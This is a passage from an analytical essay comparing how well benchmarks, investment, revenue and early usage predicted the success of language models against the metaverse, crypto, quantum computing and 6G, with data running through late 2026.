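Model size mattered less. A version of Minerva with 62 billion parameters scored only 7 points below the largest version, which had 540 billion. It was about a third the size of GPT-3 and scored roughly eight times as high.

Having models write out a solution before answering was the most important of these methods, but it had looked like a failure a year earlier, when Hendrycks and colleagues found that it lowered scores. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) found that the technique helps only in models with around 100 billion parameters, because smaller ones write fluent steps that don't follow from one another. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) puts the threshold at about 10²³ operations of training compute, which GPT-3 had already passed in 2020. So in August 2021 a careful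 forecaster could read a published result suggesting that the method didn't help, even though a model large enough to benefit from it had been available for a year.

Hendrycks and colleagues were right that MATH needed new methods. They and the forecasters didn't expect those methods to arrive within 16 months.

### Superforecasters against experts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. About half were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions on short-term questions, and the rest were specialists in the threats.

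*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the method. Participants, who were either superforecasters or experts, first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online with others of the same type. The organizers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts to argue and forecast again. Most people spent dozens of hours on it. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

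By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of each of four questions about AI. QuALITY tests the ability to answer questions about long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
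| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, though they also thought all four unlikely. The four results are not independent evidence against the superforecasters, because anyone who expected slow progress in language models would have been wrong on all four.

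In the first round, the superforecasters put only a 5 percent chance on MATH scores above 55 percent in 2024. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) says this was because they had not taken account of Minerva, which had just come out. The experts may have heard about Minerva sooner, which would explain part of the gap.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress in both areas, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate. They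 may have understood AI better, or they may just be hopeful about their own fields, and we can't tell which from these results.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules across the 38 questions, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend.

### Why careful people undershot

Expecting little change works well in most areas. The simple rules did so well because many of the tournament's questions were about rare disasters that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. A superforecaster who has learned this habit over hundreds of questions about elections and wars will naturally apply it to a test that AI models are failing. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) adds that long-range questions give slow feedback, so forecasters get few chances to find out that a habit doesn't work in a new area.

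Forecasters had very little data when the Hypermind contest opened. The MATH scores came from two families of models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and all were under 7 percent. Almost any curve would fit them. A 15-fold increase in GPT-2's size had raised its score from 5.4 to 6.9 percent, or about 1.3 points for every tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 40 percent would take another 26 tenfold increases, which reproduces the figure of 10³⁵ parameters.

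But a straight line is an odd shape for a score that can't go below 0 or above 100. Scores often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. One simple S-curve assumes that the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) multiply by a fixed amount each time the model grows by the same factor. For GPT-2, the odds rose by a factor of 1.3 with each 15-fold increase in size. The table shows what each shape implies.

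| Assumption | Parameters needed for 40% on MATH |
|---|---|
| Score rises in a straight line with each tenfold increase in size | about 10³⁵ |
| Odds of a right answer multiply with each tenfold increase in size | about 10¹⁹ |
| What happened (smaller version of Minerva, 43%) | 6 × 10¹⁰ |

Changing the shape of the curve lowers the estimate by 16 orders of magnitude, but the new estimate is still off by more than eight orders of magnitude. Both calculations change only the size of the model, so neither could account for better training text, written-out reasoning or voting.

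A forecaster could instead have asked how long hard tests usually last. GLUE and its successor had each lasted about a year. Given that record, a forecaster needed a special reason to predict that MATH would still be mostly unsolved four years later. Mathematics had resisted scaling when other language tasks hadn't, but people give that kind of reason about every new test. Two cases are a small sample, but they were more informative than a trend line through scores of 5 and 7 percent.

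Forecasters also expected spending on AI training to grow slowly. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, the tournament's superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6 to 11 percent a year, and the experts by 6 to 20 percent. Epoch AI's range was 34 to 91 percent. Over seven years, 11 percent annual growth roughly doubles spending, while Epoch AI's range multiplies it by roughly 8 to 90. Planned Obsolescence reports that both groups expected the most expensive run in 2030 to cost only $100 million to $180 million. The cost had passed $100 million by 2023.

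After Minerva, some forecasters adjusted well. In July 2022 Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group predicting the scores for June 2023. MATH scores had been rising by about 2.9 points a month, which would have taken them to 85 percent by then. The group assumed that progress would slow to about 60 percent of that pace, as it had on other tests after a big jump, which gave a forecast of 71 percent. They also listed possible improvements, such as a better method than voting, and estimated how much each would add. Steinhardt settled on 73 percent for MATH and 82 percent for MMLU. The actual scores were 69.6 and 86.4 percent. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were about as good, but Hypermind's median for MMLU that July was only 72.5 percent, too low for the second year running.

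### What a high score leaves out

A benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. In *HARP* (Yue, Madaan and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's o1-mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had similar scores on MATH, 90.0 and 86.5 percent. On the 197 hardest problems in a new collection from US competitions, o1-mini scored 41.1 percent and Gemini 9.6 percent. By September 2025, according to *RIMO* (2025), a test of olympiad problems, the best models scored above 90 percent on MATH and above 95 percent on an easier set of grade-school problems.

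The tests that replace old ones also stop distinguishing between models. When Anthropic and OpenAI released rival models in the same week of February 2026, their headline scores were nearly the same. In his lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert says that people found out which model suited them by using both. A forecaster who follows a single test will therefore see scores level off even when models are still improving.

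Leaked questions can also inflate scores. Companies train models on huge amounts of internet text, and material from both benchmarks was already online. MMLU's questions came from free online sources, and many of the MATH problems are on a public website for competition students. A model may therefore have been trained on a question and its answer before the test. This is called contamination, and outsiders can rarely measure it because companies seldom publish their training data.

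The mathematics olympiad is less prone to contamination, since its organizers set new problems every year. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, although all of them failed the sixth problem, usually one of the hardest. A year later, several systems got a perfect score of 42, according to *Hurtling through 2026*. Contamination can't explain those scores or the growing use of AI in research. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that a quarter of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4 percent in April. At least in mathematics, rising scores did lead to systems that mathematicians use.

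Scores also depend on the rules. Under the rules of the forecasting questions, the record on MATH in June 2023 was 69.6 percent. Within two months, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run its own code scored 84.3 percent, but this didn't count because the rules didn't allow calculators. A forecast of 85 percent would therefore have been about 15 points too high, though almost exactly right if the rules had allowed code.

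Even a fair, uncontaminated score can hide a serious fault. Most exams of this kind count only right answers, so a model gains nothing by admitting that it doesn't know. Blind guessing among four options scores a quarter of a point per question on average, while a blank answer scores zero. Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer would remove the advantage of blind guessing. In 2020 Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3's confidence in a subject differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. Leading models still often guess confidently, which matters more than exam results to someone who relies on a model for a medical or legal fact.

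### What could the other technologies measure?

Each of the other technologies had something that people could count from 2019 to 2022, but the counts were further from what users wanted.

| Technology | Available measure | How it moved | Link to what users wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Scores on exams, mathematics and code | Very fast | Fairly close |
| Quantum computing | Error rates | Slowly, then fast from 2024 | Close, but few users yet |
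| Virtual reality | Resolution, weight and price of headsets | Steadily | Loose |
| Blockchain | Payments per second | Fast on some newer networks | Loose |
| 6G | Target speeds | Nothing to test yet | Weak, judging by 5G |

Meta's headsets went from about 2.3 million pixels per eye in the first Quest, in 2019, to about 4.6 million in the Quest 3, in 2023. Yet Reality Labs, the Meta division that makes them, earned less in 2023 than in 2021. Higher resolution makes a headset nicer to use, but it doesn't show whether people would rather hold a meeting in one than on a laptop. A company could have tested that by giving headsets to office teams and recording how many still chose them three months later. Nobody published a yearly score of this kind.

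Blockchain developers did compete on payments per second, and some newer networks advertised thousands. But the easiest way to raise that number is to have fewer, more powerful computers agree on each entry, which gives up some of the independence that justifies using a blockchain. At the limit, the system would be an ordinary database. A more useful benchmark for the company ledgers would have compared the cost of the same job on a blockchain and on a database, but promoters had little reason to publish one.

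Engineers had target speeds for 6G but no equipment to test. The best guide was 5G. It met its official requirements, but operators' revenue stayed roughly flat, so a network can pass every technical test without its customers noticing.

The absence of a good measure was, to some extent, a warning. If a promoter can name a task that the product fails today and might pass next year, outsiders can check its progress. Nobody could name such a task for the claim that a fifth or more of online shopping would move into virtual worlds, so the 2022 forecasts relied on interviews.

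But benchmark progress did not always predict a technology's adoption or economic effect. Stablecoins spread without any benchmark because their value depends mostly on who else accepts them, which no laboratory can test. The same was true of the telephone. Chess computers had excellent scores that rose for decades, and one beat the world champion in 1997, but their effect on the economy was negligible.

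MMLU tested 57 subjects, whereas a chess rating measures only chess. In 2020 GPT-3, without special training in any of the subjects, scored above chance on most of them, including 69 percent on US foreign policy. Its average was below what a good student would get in a single subject, which made it easy to dismiss, but no earlier program had done even that well across so many subjects.

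## Did investment give a signal?

In 2022 investors put about nine times as much money into crypto startups as into generative AI startups. ChatGPT came out that November. A ranking of the technologies by money raised would have put language models near the bottom, and they attracted large sums only after the public had started using them.

### Who got the money before ChatGPT

No organization counted all five technologies the same way, so the table combines several counts. The research firm CB Insights tracked venture funding for blockchain startups. McKinsey used Crunchbase data to total investment in metaverse companies, and tracked quantum startups separately. The 2022 figure for generative AI (programs that produce text, pictures or code) comes from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*. The 2021 figure comes from *Global trends in AI investment and enterprise deployment*,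 a summary of Stanford's next edition by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

| Technology | 2020 ($ billion) | 2021 ($ billion) | 2022 ($ billion) | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto and blockchain | 3 | 25 | 27 | Venture funding for startups |
| Metaverse | 6 | 13 | 5 to 10, to May only | Venture capital and private equity |
| Generative AI | No comparable figure | Under 5 | 3 | Private investment in startups, including makers of image generators |
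| Quantum technology | Under 1 | 2.3 | 2.4 | Startups; the 2020 figure covers computing only |

The table has no row for 6G because most of its money came from governments and from equipment makers' own research budgets. The European Union, for example, set aside €900 million for network research from 2021 to 2027.

Language models therefore did draw less venture funding than crypto or the metaverse, as expected. But the generative AI figure omits a lot of spending. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2025), which republishes Stanford's series, excludes public companies and whatever companies spend on their own research, wages and infrastructure, so it counts none of the money Google used to build its PaLM model.

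In 2022, crypto received about $24 billion more investment than generative AI, a gap equal to some 60 percent of the entire research and development budget of Alphabet, Google's parent company. These figures leave out what large companies spent on their own language models, but even the combined spending of several such companies probably did not close the gap, since GPT-3 had cost about $5 million to train.

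The choice of category matters more. Private investment in AI of every kind was about $132 billion in 2021, far more than crypto received, so someone who bet on "AI" would have picked the best-funded field. Less than 4 percent of that money went to generative AI. Stanford HAI reports that total AI investment then fell two years in a row, to about $96 billion in 2023, while funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold that year, to $25.2 billion. A forecaster watching only the total would have seen investment falling just as language models took off.

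Funding for crypto startups probably followed crypto prices more than the usefulness of the products. It grew eightfold between 2020 and 2021, while bitcoin rose from about $7,000 to a peak near $69,000. Investors could also often take tokens instead of shares and sell them within a year or two, long before anyone knew whether the product worked.

### How the metaverse got $120 billion

McKinsey announced in June 2022 that companies and investors had already put more than $120 billion into the metaverse that year. This would be over four times what crypto startups raised in all of 2022. In November McKinsey split the total into three parts, in a slide deck that was also called *Value creation in the metaverse* (2022):

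| Part | Amount ($ billion) | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases of whole companies | 90 to 100 | Crunchbase, January to May 2022 |
| Companies' own budgets | 15 to 20 | Extrapolated from a sample of 30 companies |
| Venture capital and private equity | 5 to 10 | Crunchbase, January to May 2022 |

More than half of the $120 billion was a single deal, Microsoft's planned $69 billion purchase of Activision Blizzard, the games company behind *Call of Duty* and *Candy Crush*. Microsoft said the deal would provide "building blocks for the metaverse", so McKinsey had some reason to include it. But Microsoft didn't complete the purchase until October 2023, and the money went to Activision's shareholders. Buying a company doesn't by itself build anything new. Activision's customers were already spending more than $8 billion a year on its games, and few would have described that as spending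 on a metaverse.

McKinsey counted $96 billion of purchases and investments in the first five months of 2022. Without Activision, the total was $27 billion, or about $65 billion a year at the same pace, compared with $57 billion in 2021. Investment was still growing, but only slightly.

The estimate of companies' own budgets is also fragile, because a few big spenders can dominate a sample of 30. Meta's Reality Labs alone lost $13.7 billion in 2022, nearly as much as McKinsey's lower estimate for all companies worldwide.

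The figure became more misleading as people repeated it. McKinsey's *What is the metaverse* (2022) states that metaverse companies raised more than $10 billion in 2021, and in the next sentence that more than $120 billion had "flowed into the metaverse" so far in 2022. The two amounts measure different things, but a reader would naturally conclude that funding had grown twelvefold. MediaPost's *McKinsey Values Metaverse At $5T Economy By 2030* (2022) credited the whole $120 billion to venture capital and private-equity firms. PocketGamer.biz (2022) reported that the same investors had gone from $13 billion in 2021 to more than $120 billion in half a year. They had put in $5 billion to $10 billion in five months, a pace between slightly slower than 2021's and nearly twice as fast.

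### Money from customers

In 2022, customer spending was no better a signal than investment, even though customers pay for what a product does now and investors pay for what they hope it will become.

| Technology | Company | Revenue in 2022 | Revenue in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | OpenAI | Under $30 million | About $3.7 billion |
| Crypto | Coinbase, an exchange | $3.2 billion | $6.6 billion |
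| Metaverse | Meta's Reality Labs | $2.2 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Quantum computing | IonQ, a hardware maker | $11 million | $43 million |

In 2022 investors put about $100 into generative AI for every dollar of OpenAI's revenue, and about $8 into crypto for every dollar of Coinbase's. Other companies in both fields had revenue too, so the true ratios were lower. These numbers made crypto look like the stronger business, but Coinbase earned most of its money from trading fees, which customers paid to bet on crypto. When prices fell, customers bet less, and Coinbase's revenue fell by more than half from $7.8 billion in 2021.

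Revenue growth separated the technologies much better than investment did, but only from 2023 onwards, when it was no longer much of a forecast. Quantum computing companies earned perhaps $700 million in 2024, still far less than the $2 billion or so that quantum technology startups raised, and 6G has no customers yet.

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, though its quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144 percent to about 47 percent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Most of the revenue comes from customers who pay for the amount of text and other data that the models process, and less comes from subscriptions (MarketWatch, 2026, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*). This is fairly strong evidence of usefulness, because people can forget to cancel a subscription but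 pay for usage only when they use the product. However, some of these customers are startups spending their own investors' money, so some of the revenue depends on the investment boom.

Anthropic's profits are less clear. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Nolan reports that the company mainly blamed computing power bought on short contracts, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead. The third quarter's net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. When the company becomes more valuable, so do the notes, and the company has to record the increase as a loss. Much of the net loss therefore came from investors valuing Anthropic more highly.

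OpenAI is in a weaker position. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* puts OpenAI's second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion and its operating loss at $12.3 billion, so the company spent about $2.80 for every dollar it took in.

### Can Anthropic pay its bills?

Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the latest quarter's rate. The total is a poor guide to the immediate risk. 吕 (2026) reports in *Anthropic更新招股书*, written for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, that about half of the money is due by the end of 2030. About $214 billion depends on conditions such as partners finding finance and regulators giving approval.

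The nearer test is the roughly $70 billion in commitments that Anthropic must pay between October 2026 and September 2027, which is about a year's revenue at its current rate. In the first nine months of 2026, it spent 57 percent of its revenue on computing and infrastructure. To keep to that share, it would need about $122 billion in revenue over the twelve months. Growth of 25 percent a quarter, about half the latest rate, would be enough. At 10 percent a quarter, revenue would be $87 billion, and the commitments would take up 80 percent of it, before staff costs.

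Prices could determine which of these happens. Anthropic told investors that price cuts and discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Customers gain from cheaper models, but a company with fixed bills has to sell more to avoid being worse off.

### The forecaster who expected the bill

Alex Danco, a technology writer, predicted much of this before GPT-3 existed. Danco (2019) argued in *Ten Predictions for the 2020s* that AI businesses would face heavy fixed and variable costs. Ordinary software is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer, whereas an AI system must do new calculations for every request. Danco expected this to favor market leaders and whoever could raise the most money. He compared this to the way the Japanese company SoftBank had given startups such as WeWork enormous sums so that they could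 outspend their rivals.

Danco reviewed the list halfway through the decade in *10 Predictions for the 2020s* and gave this prediction a B−. He was right that AI would need huge amounts of capital, but he had expected the companies selling AI applications to raise and spend it. Instead, the developers of the largest models and the cloud companies did. He had also expected the money to go into software for single industries, but AI spread first through tasks common to most industries, such as search, writing code and customer support. The verdict is *partly met*.

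Danco's idea that capital protects the leader looks weaker now than it did at his review, because Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI in revenue. But both companies have raised so much that a small newcomer could hardly copy them, so he may still have been right that capital limits who can compete.

Danco's method was better than the market-size forecasts of the period, which guessed what share of the economy AI would take. He started with the cost of serving one customer and worked out how companies would have to behave. But this gave him no information about how useful AI would become, and in the same list he predicted that the decade's big speculative bubble would be in biotech.

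### The case that AI is a bubble

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. CBS News' *Tech stocks crushed as Nasdaq tumbles more than 600 points* attributed a fall in late October to disappointing results from Alphabet, Amazon and Intel. A worse fall came on 5 November. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported that Nvidia was down 9 percent during the day and the rival chip maker AMD 15 percent. The cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, reached a record.

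A fall in share prices doesn't show that customers have lost interest. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, tied the November fall to elections two days earlier, in which voters had rejected data centers. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30 percent of the US capacity expected in 2028 at risk. If investors were worried mainly about permission to build, the fall is weak evidence about whether AI is useful. But they also worried about financing and the returns on AI spending, as one would expect in a bubble.

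The debt is a better argument than the share prices. The Bank of England estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular if, for example, a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer.

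Anthropic describes a similar weakness in its own supply. Some of the partners building its capacity depend on outside lenders, so that capacity could arrive late, shrink or cost more if credit tightens. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, made the general point in October when he said "Not everybody always wins" (Dina, 2026, *‘Not everybody always wins’*).

Defenders can answer that earlier bubbles often had little revenue behind them, whereas Anthropic's sales grew twelvefold in a year. That growth is good evidence that people want the product, but weaker evidence that investors haven't paid too much, since a fast-growing company can still be worth less than its price. By early November, the market had begun to reprice both leading developers. Yicai reported that investors were considering a value of about $1.5 trillion for Anthropic, down from about $2 trillion, and that OpenAI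 had lowered its target from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion.

### Why investors can lose while the technology wins

In the 1840s British investors rushed to finance railways. Share prices fell by about two thirds between 1845 and 1850, but the network grew about fourfold during the decade, and people used it for generations. After the dot-com boom, the Nasdaq fell 78 percent from its March 2000 peak and didn't recover until 2015. Telecom companies had laid far more fiber-optic cable than anyone then needed, and several went bankrupt. Internet companies later used the cheap capacity.

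Suppose a railway saves its users £20 million a year compared with carts and canals. If one company owns the only line, it can charge nearly £20 million more than its running costs and keep most of the benefit. If a rival builds a second line beside it, the two will undercut each other until fares barely cover the running costs. The public still saves £20 million a year, but neither company earns back what it spent on track. Heavy investment makes this more likely because it pays for the second line.

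Investors can also profit from a technology that isn't transformative. Many early buyers of bitcoin became rich, although bitcoin has changed little about how most people work or pay. Investors' gains and losses are therefore a poor measure of whether a technology is transformative.

Cable and railway track last for decades, but AI chips fall behind newer ones within a few years, so a crash in AI investment would leave less of lasting use. The buildings and power connections would still be valuable, and people could go on using the existing models, but the next models would be harder to pay for. Much of the growth in training compute has relied on investors' willingness to fund losses, so if they stopped, AI progress could slow even while customers were buying more than ever.

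## Did early use give a signal?

Early use gave a signal by 2022, but it came from continued use rather than the number of users. The Pew Research Center found in 2021 that 16 percent of American adults had invested in, traded or used cryptocurrency, far more than had used any language model. But many programmers who tried a language model kept using it. Surveys of people's plans pointed to the metaverse instead.

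### What people said they would do

In November 2022 McKinsey reported that 59 percent of the consumers it surveyed would rather do at least one activity in a virtual world than in person. Among the executives surveyed, 95 percent expected the metaverse to have a positive effect on their industry, and a quarter expected it to bring in more than 15 percent of their revenue within five years. According to McKinsey's *Let's meet in the metaverse*, the average respondent to a consumer survey that year expected to spend nearly four hours a day in the metaverse by 2027.

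Most people can choose "at least one activity" even when each activity appeals to few of them. Suppose a survey lists ten activities, and each appeals to 8.5 percent of people. If those preferences are independent, 59 percent of people will choose at least one. It was also easy for the executives to predict a positive effect, since any small gain counts as one. Only 31 percent of them expected significant change in how their industry operates.

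Some of the survey answers are hard to believe. McKinsey's *Probing reality and myth in the metaverse* reported that roughly 10 percent of the population had already tried dating in augmented reality or the metaverse, and that most of them enjoyed it more than dating in person. Among American adults, that would be about 26 million people. Meta's Horizon Worlds had fewer than 200,000 monthly users that autumn. Other platforms existed, but many respondents probably understood the question differently than McKinsey did. Some may have counted a video call with a cartoon filter.

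Gartner (2022) surveyed 324 American consumers that January, and 35 percent had never heard of the metaverse. Another 58 percent had heard of it but couldn't explain it, and 6 percent were comfortable explaining it. Among those who had heard of it, 18 percent were excited about it, which is about 12 percent of the whole sample. The margin of error was about five points, but a larger survey had similar results. PC Gamer's *People can't explain what the metaverse is* describes a March 2022 survey of more than 3,000 people in China, the US and the UK, in which 74 percent had heard of the metaverse and few could explain it.

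So most people who forecast their own hours in the metaverse were guessing about something they couldn't describe. Gartner's analyst said the findings were a reason to "temper short term expectations". Gartner published its own forecast of daily metaverse use that same month.

Companies' lack of interest was a better guide to blockchain's prospects. Furlonger and Uzureau (2022), of Gartner, reported that from 2016 to 2021 an average of 45 percent of chief information officers said their organization had no interest in blockchain. They concluded that these officers were behind the times, and warned that companies that didn't speed up their blockchain projects risked permanently losing a competitive edge. One of their success stories was the shipping ledger TradeLens, which processed more than 700 million events and 6 million documents a year. Its owners announced its closure less than nine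 months later.

TradeLens had plenty of activity, but that was weak evidence of demand, because shipping companies' computers can log a container's arrival automatically, whether or not anyone would pay for the record. The 45 percent figure is weak evidence too, because in 2020 most chief information officers would probably have said they had no interest in language models either. A forecaster couldn't have predicted which technology would fail from their indifference alone.

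### Language models before ChatGPT

In June 2020, OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3, letting other companies' programs send text to the model and get text back. Nine months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported more than 300 applications, tens of thousands of developers and an average of 4.5 billion words a day. One customer used GPT-3 to summarize feedback from surveys and support chats, and another used it to answer questions typed into a search box. OpenAI reviewed every application before allowing full use, which probably kept these numbers lower.

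The large volume of words brought in little revenue. Even if the volume had stayed at its March 2021 level, OpenAI's 2022 revenue of under $30 million would work out to less than two cents per thousand words. A forecaster could tell that developers were experimenting, but not whether their customers wanted what they built.

GitHub Copilot gave better evidence. Copilot, a tool from Microsoft's code-hosting service GitHub, suggests the next lines as a programmer types. It ran on Codex, an OpenAI model trained on publicly available code. A trial version came out in the summer of 2021. That October, Axios' *GitHub sees uptick in coders using AI assistant* (2021) reported that half of the developers who had tried it were still using it. In some programming languages, Copilot was suggesting about 30 percent of newly written code. By June 2022, when the paid version came out at $10 a month, 1.2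 million developers had joined the trial, according to GitHub (2022). In files where it was switched on, Copilot was writing nearly 40 percent of the code in popular languages such as Python.

Skeptics also had numbers. ITPro's *GitHub makes Copilot generally available despite weak effectiveness* reported that developers accepted only 26 percent of Copilot's suggestions. But developers can dismiss a bad suggestion quickly. At a 26 percent acceptance rate, the tool saves time overall if each accepted suggestion saves about three times the time needed to read and dismiss a bad one. Academics at New York University raised a more serious objection. They found security flaws in 40 percent of the code Copilot produced in their study, and those flaws could later take up more time than the tool had saved.

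Microsoft (2022) told investors in late July that more than 400,000 people had subscribed to GitHub Copilot in the first month after its general release, a third as many as had joined the trial. At full price, they would bring in $48 million a year, more than all of OpenAI's revenue in 2022. However, according to SiliconANGLE's *GitHub's AI-powered developer assistant Copilot is now available to all programmers* (2022), new customers got 60 days free, so anyone who had started with the free period hadn't yet paid. Subscriptions did last, and by early 2024 Microsoft had more than 1.3 million people paying for Copilot, 30 percent more than a quarter earlier.

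The difference between Horizon Worlds and Copilot should have stood out at the time to anyone who compared how many people came back. Most Horizon Worlds users didn't return after the first month, according to internal documents described by Fortune (2022). But Copilot's early testers had chosen to try a tool made for their job, and GitHub was publishing its usage figures to promote it. Those figures were good evidence that language models would be useful for programming, and much weaker evidence that office workers and schoolchildren would soon be using them too.

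### ChatGPT's first months

ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, according to Fortune (2023). The bank UBS estimated that 100 million people used it in January 2023, two months after its launch, according to a Reuters story in the Cyprus Mail (2023). TikTok took about nine months from its global launch to reach that number, and Instagram took two and a half years.

UBS's estimate relied on web traffic data from Similarweb, so it is approximate. It also didn't show whether people were using ChatGPT seriously. About 13 million people visited on an average day, or 13 percent of the monthly total, so the average user came on about four days that month. That could fit either a useful tool or a craze in which new visitors kept replacing bored ones.

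To tell these apart, one has to follow people who joined at the same time and see whether they use the product more or less over the following months. Data published in 2025 showed that every such group came to use ChatGPT more. Outsiders had no such data in January 2023, though by then there was little left to forecast.

### Two products from one company

Meta has promoted both a metaverse, Horizon Worlds, and an AI agent, Muse, which can shop for its owner and connect to services such as email and calendars. Meta could reach billions of people with both products, so differences in reach explain little of the gap between their early results. The table combines Meta's figures for Muse with leaked figures for Horizon Worlds from Fortune and Meyer (2023), in *Meta’s flagship metaverse is floundering, and it wants teens to rescue it*.

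| | Horizon Worlds | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Time since launch | 14 months (February 2023) | A month and a half (October 2026) |
| Users | Just above 200,000 a month | More than 10 million set up, in the US and Canada |
| Coming back | 11 percent weekly retention | About 25 percent use it on any given day |
| Spending | About $10,000 inside its worlds in total, by October 2022 | More than a quarter of users shop with it, at over $200 per purchase on average |

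Fifty average purchases through Muse add up to more than everything people had spent inside Horizon's worlds by October 2022. But most of the Muse money goes to shops, and Meta has only started working on how to take a fee. Muse also had better retention, even though its figure measures daily use, which is a harder test than the weekly use measured for Horizon.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because in early 2023 Horizon Worlds required a headset costing hundreds of dollars, while Muse users could start on a phone they already had. But Horizon didn't become popular when it came to phones either. The Muse figures also come from a chief executive talking to investors about a very new product, and the first people to try an agent are likely to be the most enthusiastic.

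Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Muse's daily use was more than twice what Threads, Meta's rival to X, had started with. Threads has since overtaken X in monthly users, which is a reason for caution about using early retention as a signal. A company with enough reach and patience can sometimes rescue a product with a weak start. Meta also tried this with Horizon Worlds, setting a goal of a million monthly users by the end of 2023 after missing its 2022 target.

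A large user base doesn't guarantee paying customers for language models either. Microsoft sells an AI assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, to companies that already use its office software. In January 2026 the assistant had 15 million paid seats among 450 million subscribers, or about 3 percent, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Several times as many people were using a chat version at no extra charge. Programmers had adopted GitHub Copilot much more readily, though Microsoft owned it too and it also ran on language models. A forecaster who expected all office workers to adopt an assistant as readily as programmers had would have overestimated uptake.

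### How far has use become profit?

About half of American workers now use AI at work, but most of them use it lightly. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports Gallup figures for the third quarter of 2026, when 53 percent used it at least a few times a year and 16 percent used it daily. Frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing, though most reported no change in mental effort. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) cites another study Gallup took part in, which found that 28 percent use AI at least weekly.

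The GenAI Adoption Tracker, based on a national survey of adults aged 18 to 64, also estimates the working hours spent using generative AI and the hours it saves. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2 percent of workers used it for their jobs in May 2026, up from 40.7 percent six months earlier. Workers spent 6.3 percent of all working hours using it and saved time equal to 2.2 percent of those hours. If users work average hours, a user with a 40-hour week spends about five and a half hours with AI and saves about two.

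A smaller share of firms than of workers use AI, partly because workers often start using it on their own and because most firms are small. The US Census Bureau asks businesses directly, and Fortune (2026) reported that in spring 2026, 35.3 percent of firms with more than 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.5 percent of those with 20 to 49. Fortune's December story *Goldman crunches the layoff math* put the share at a quarter for all businesses and more than 60 percent in computing and publishing.

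Profits have changed much less. In McKinsey's August survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, a share that had stayed flat. Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the whole economy, but it found gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). The 30 percent figure is probably too high, because companies with good results have more reason to measure and announce them. In the same analysis, only 10 percent of S&P 500 managements had quantified AI's effect in any specific use, and 1 percent had quantified its effect on earnings (Fortune 2026).

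Even the tracker's estimate of time saved would be hard to detect in national statistics. About 60 percent of US income goes to workers, so if they turned every saved hour into extra work, which they probably don't, output would rise by roughly 1.3 percent. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release, that is less than 0.4 percent a year, which is smaller than ordinary swings in productivity.

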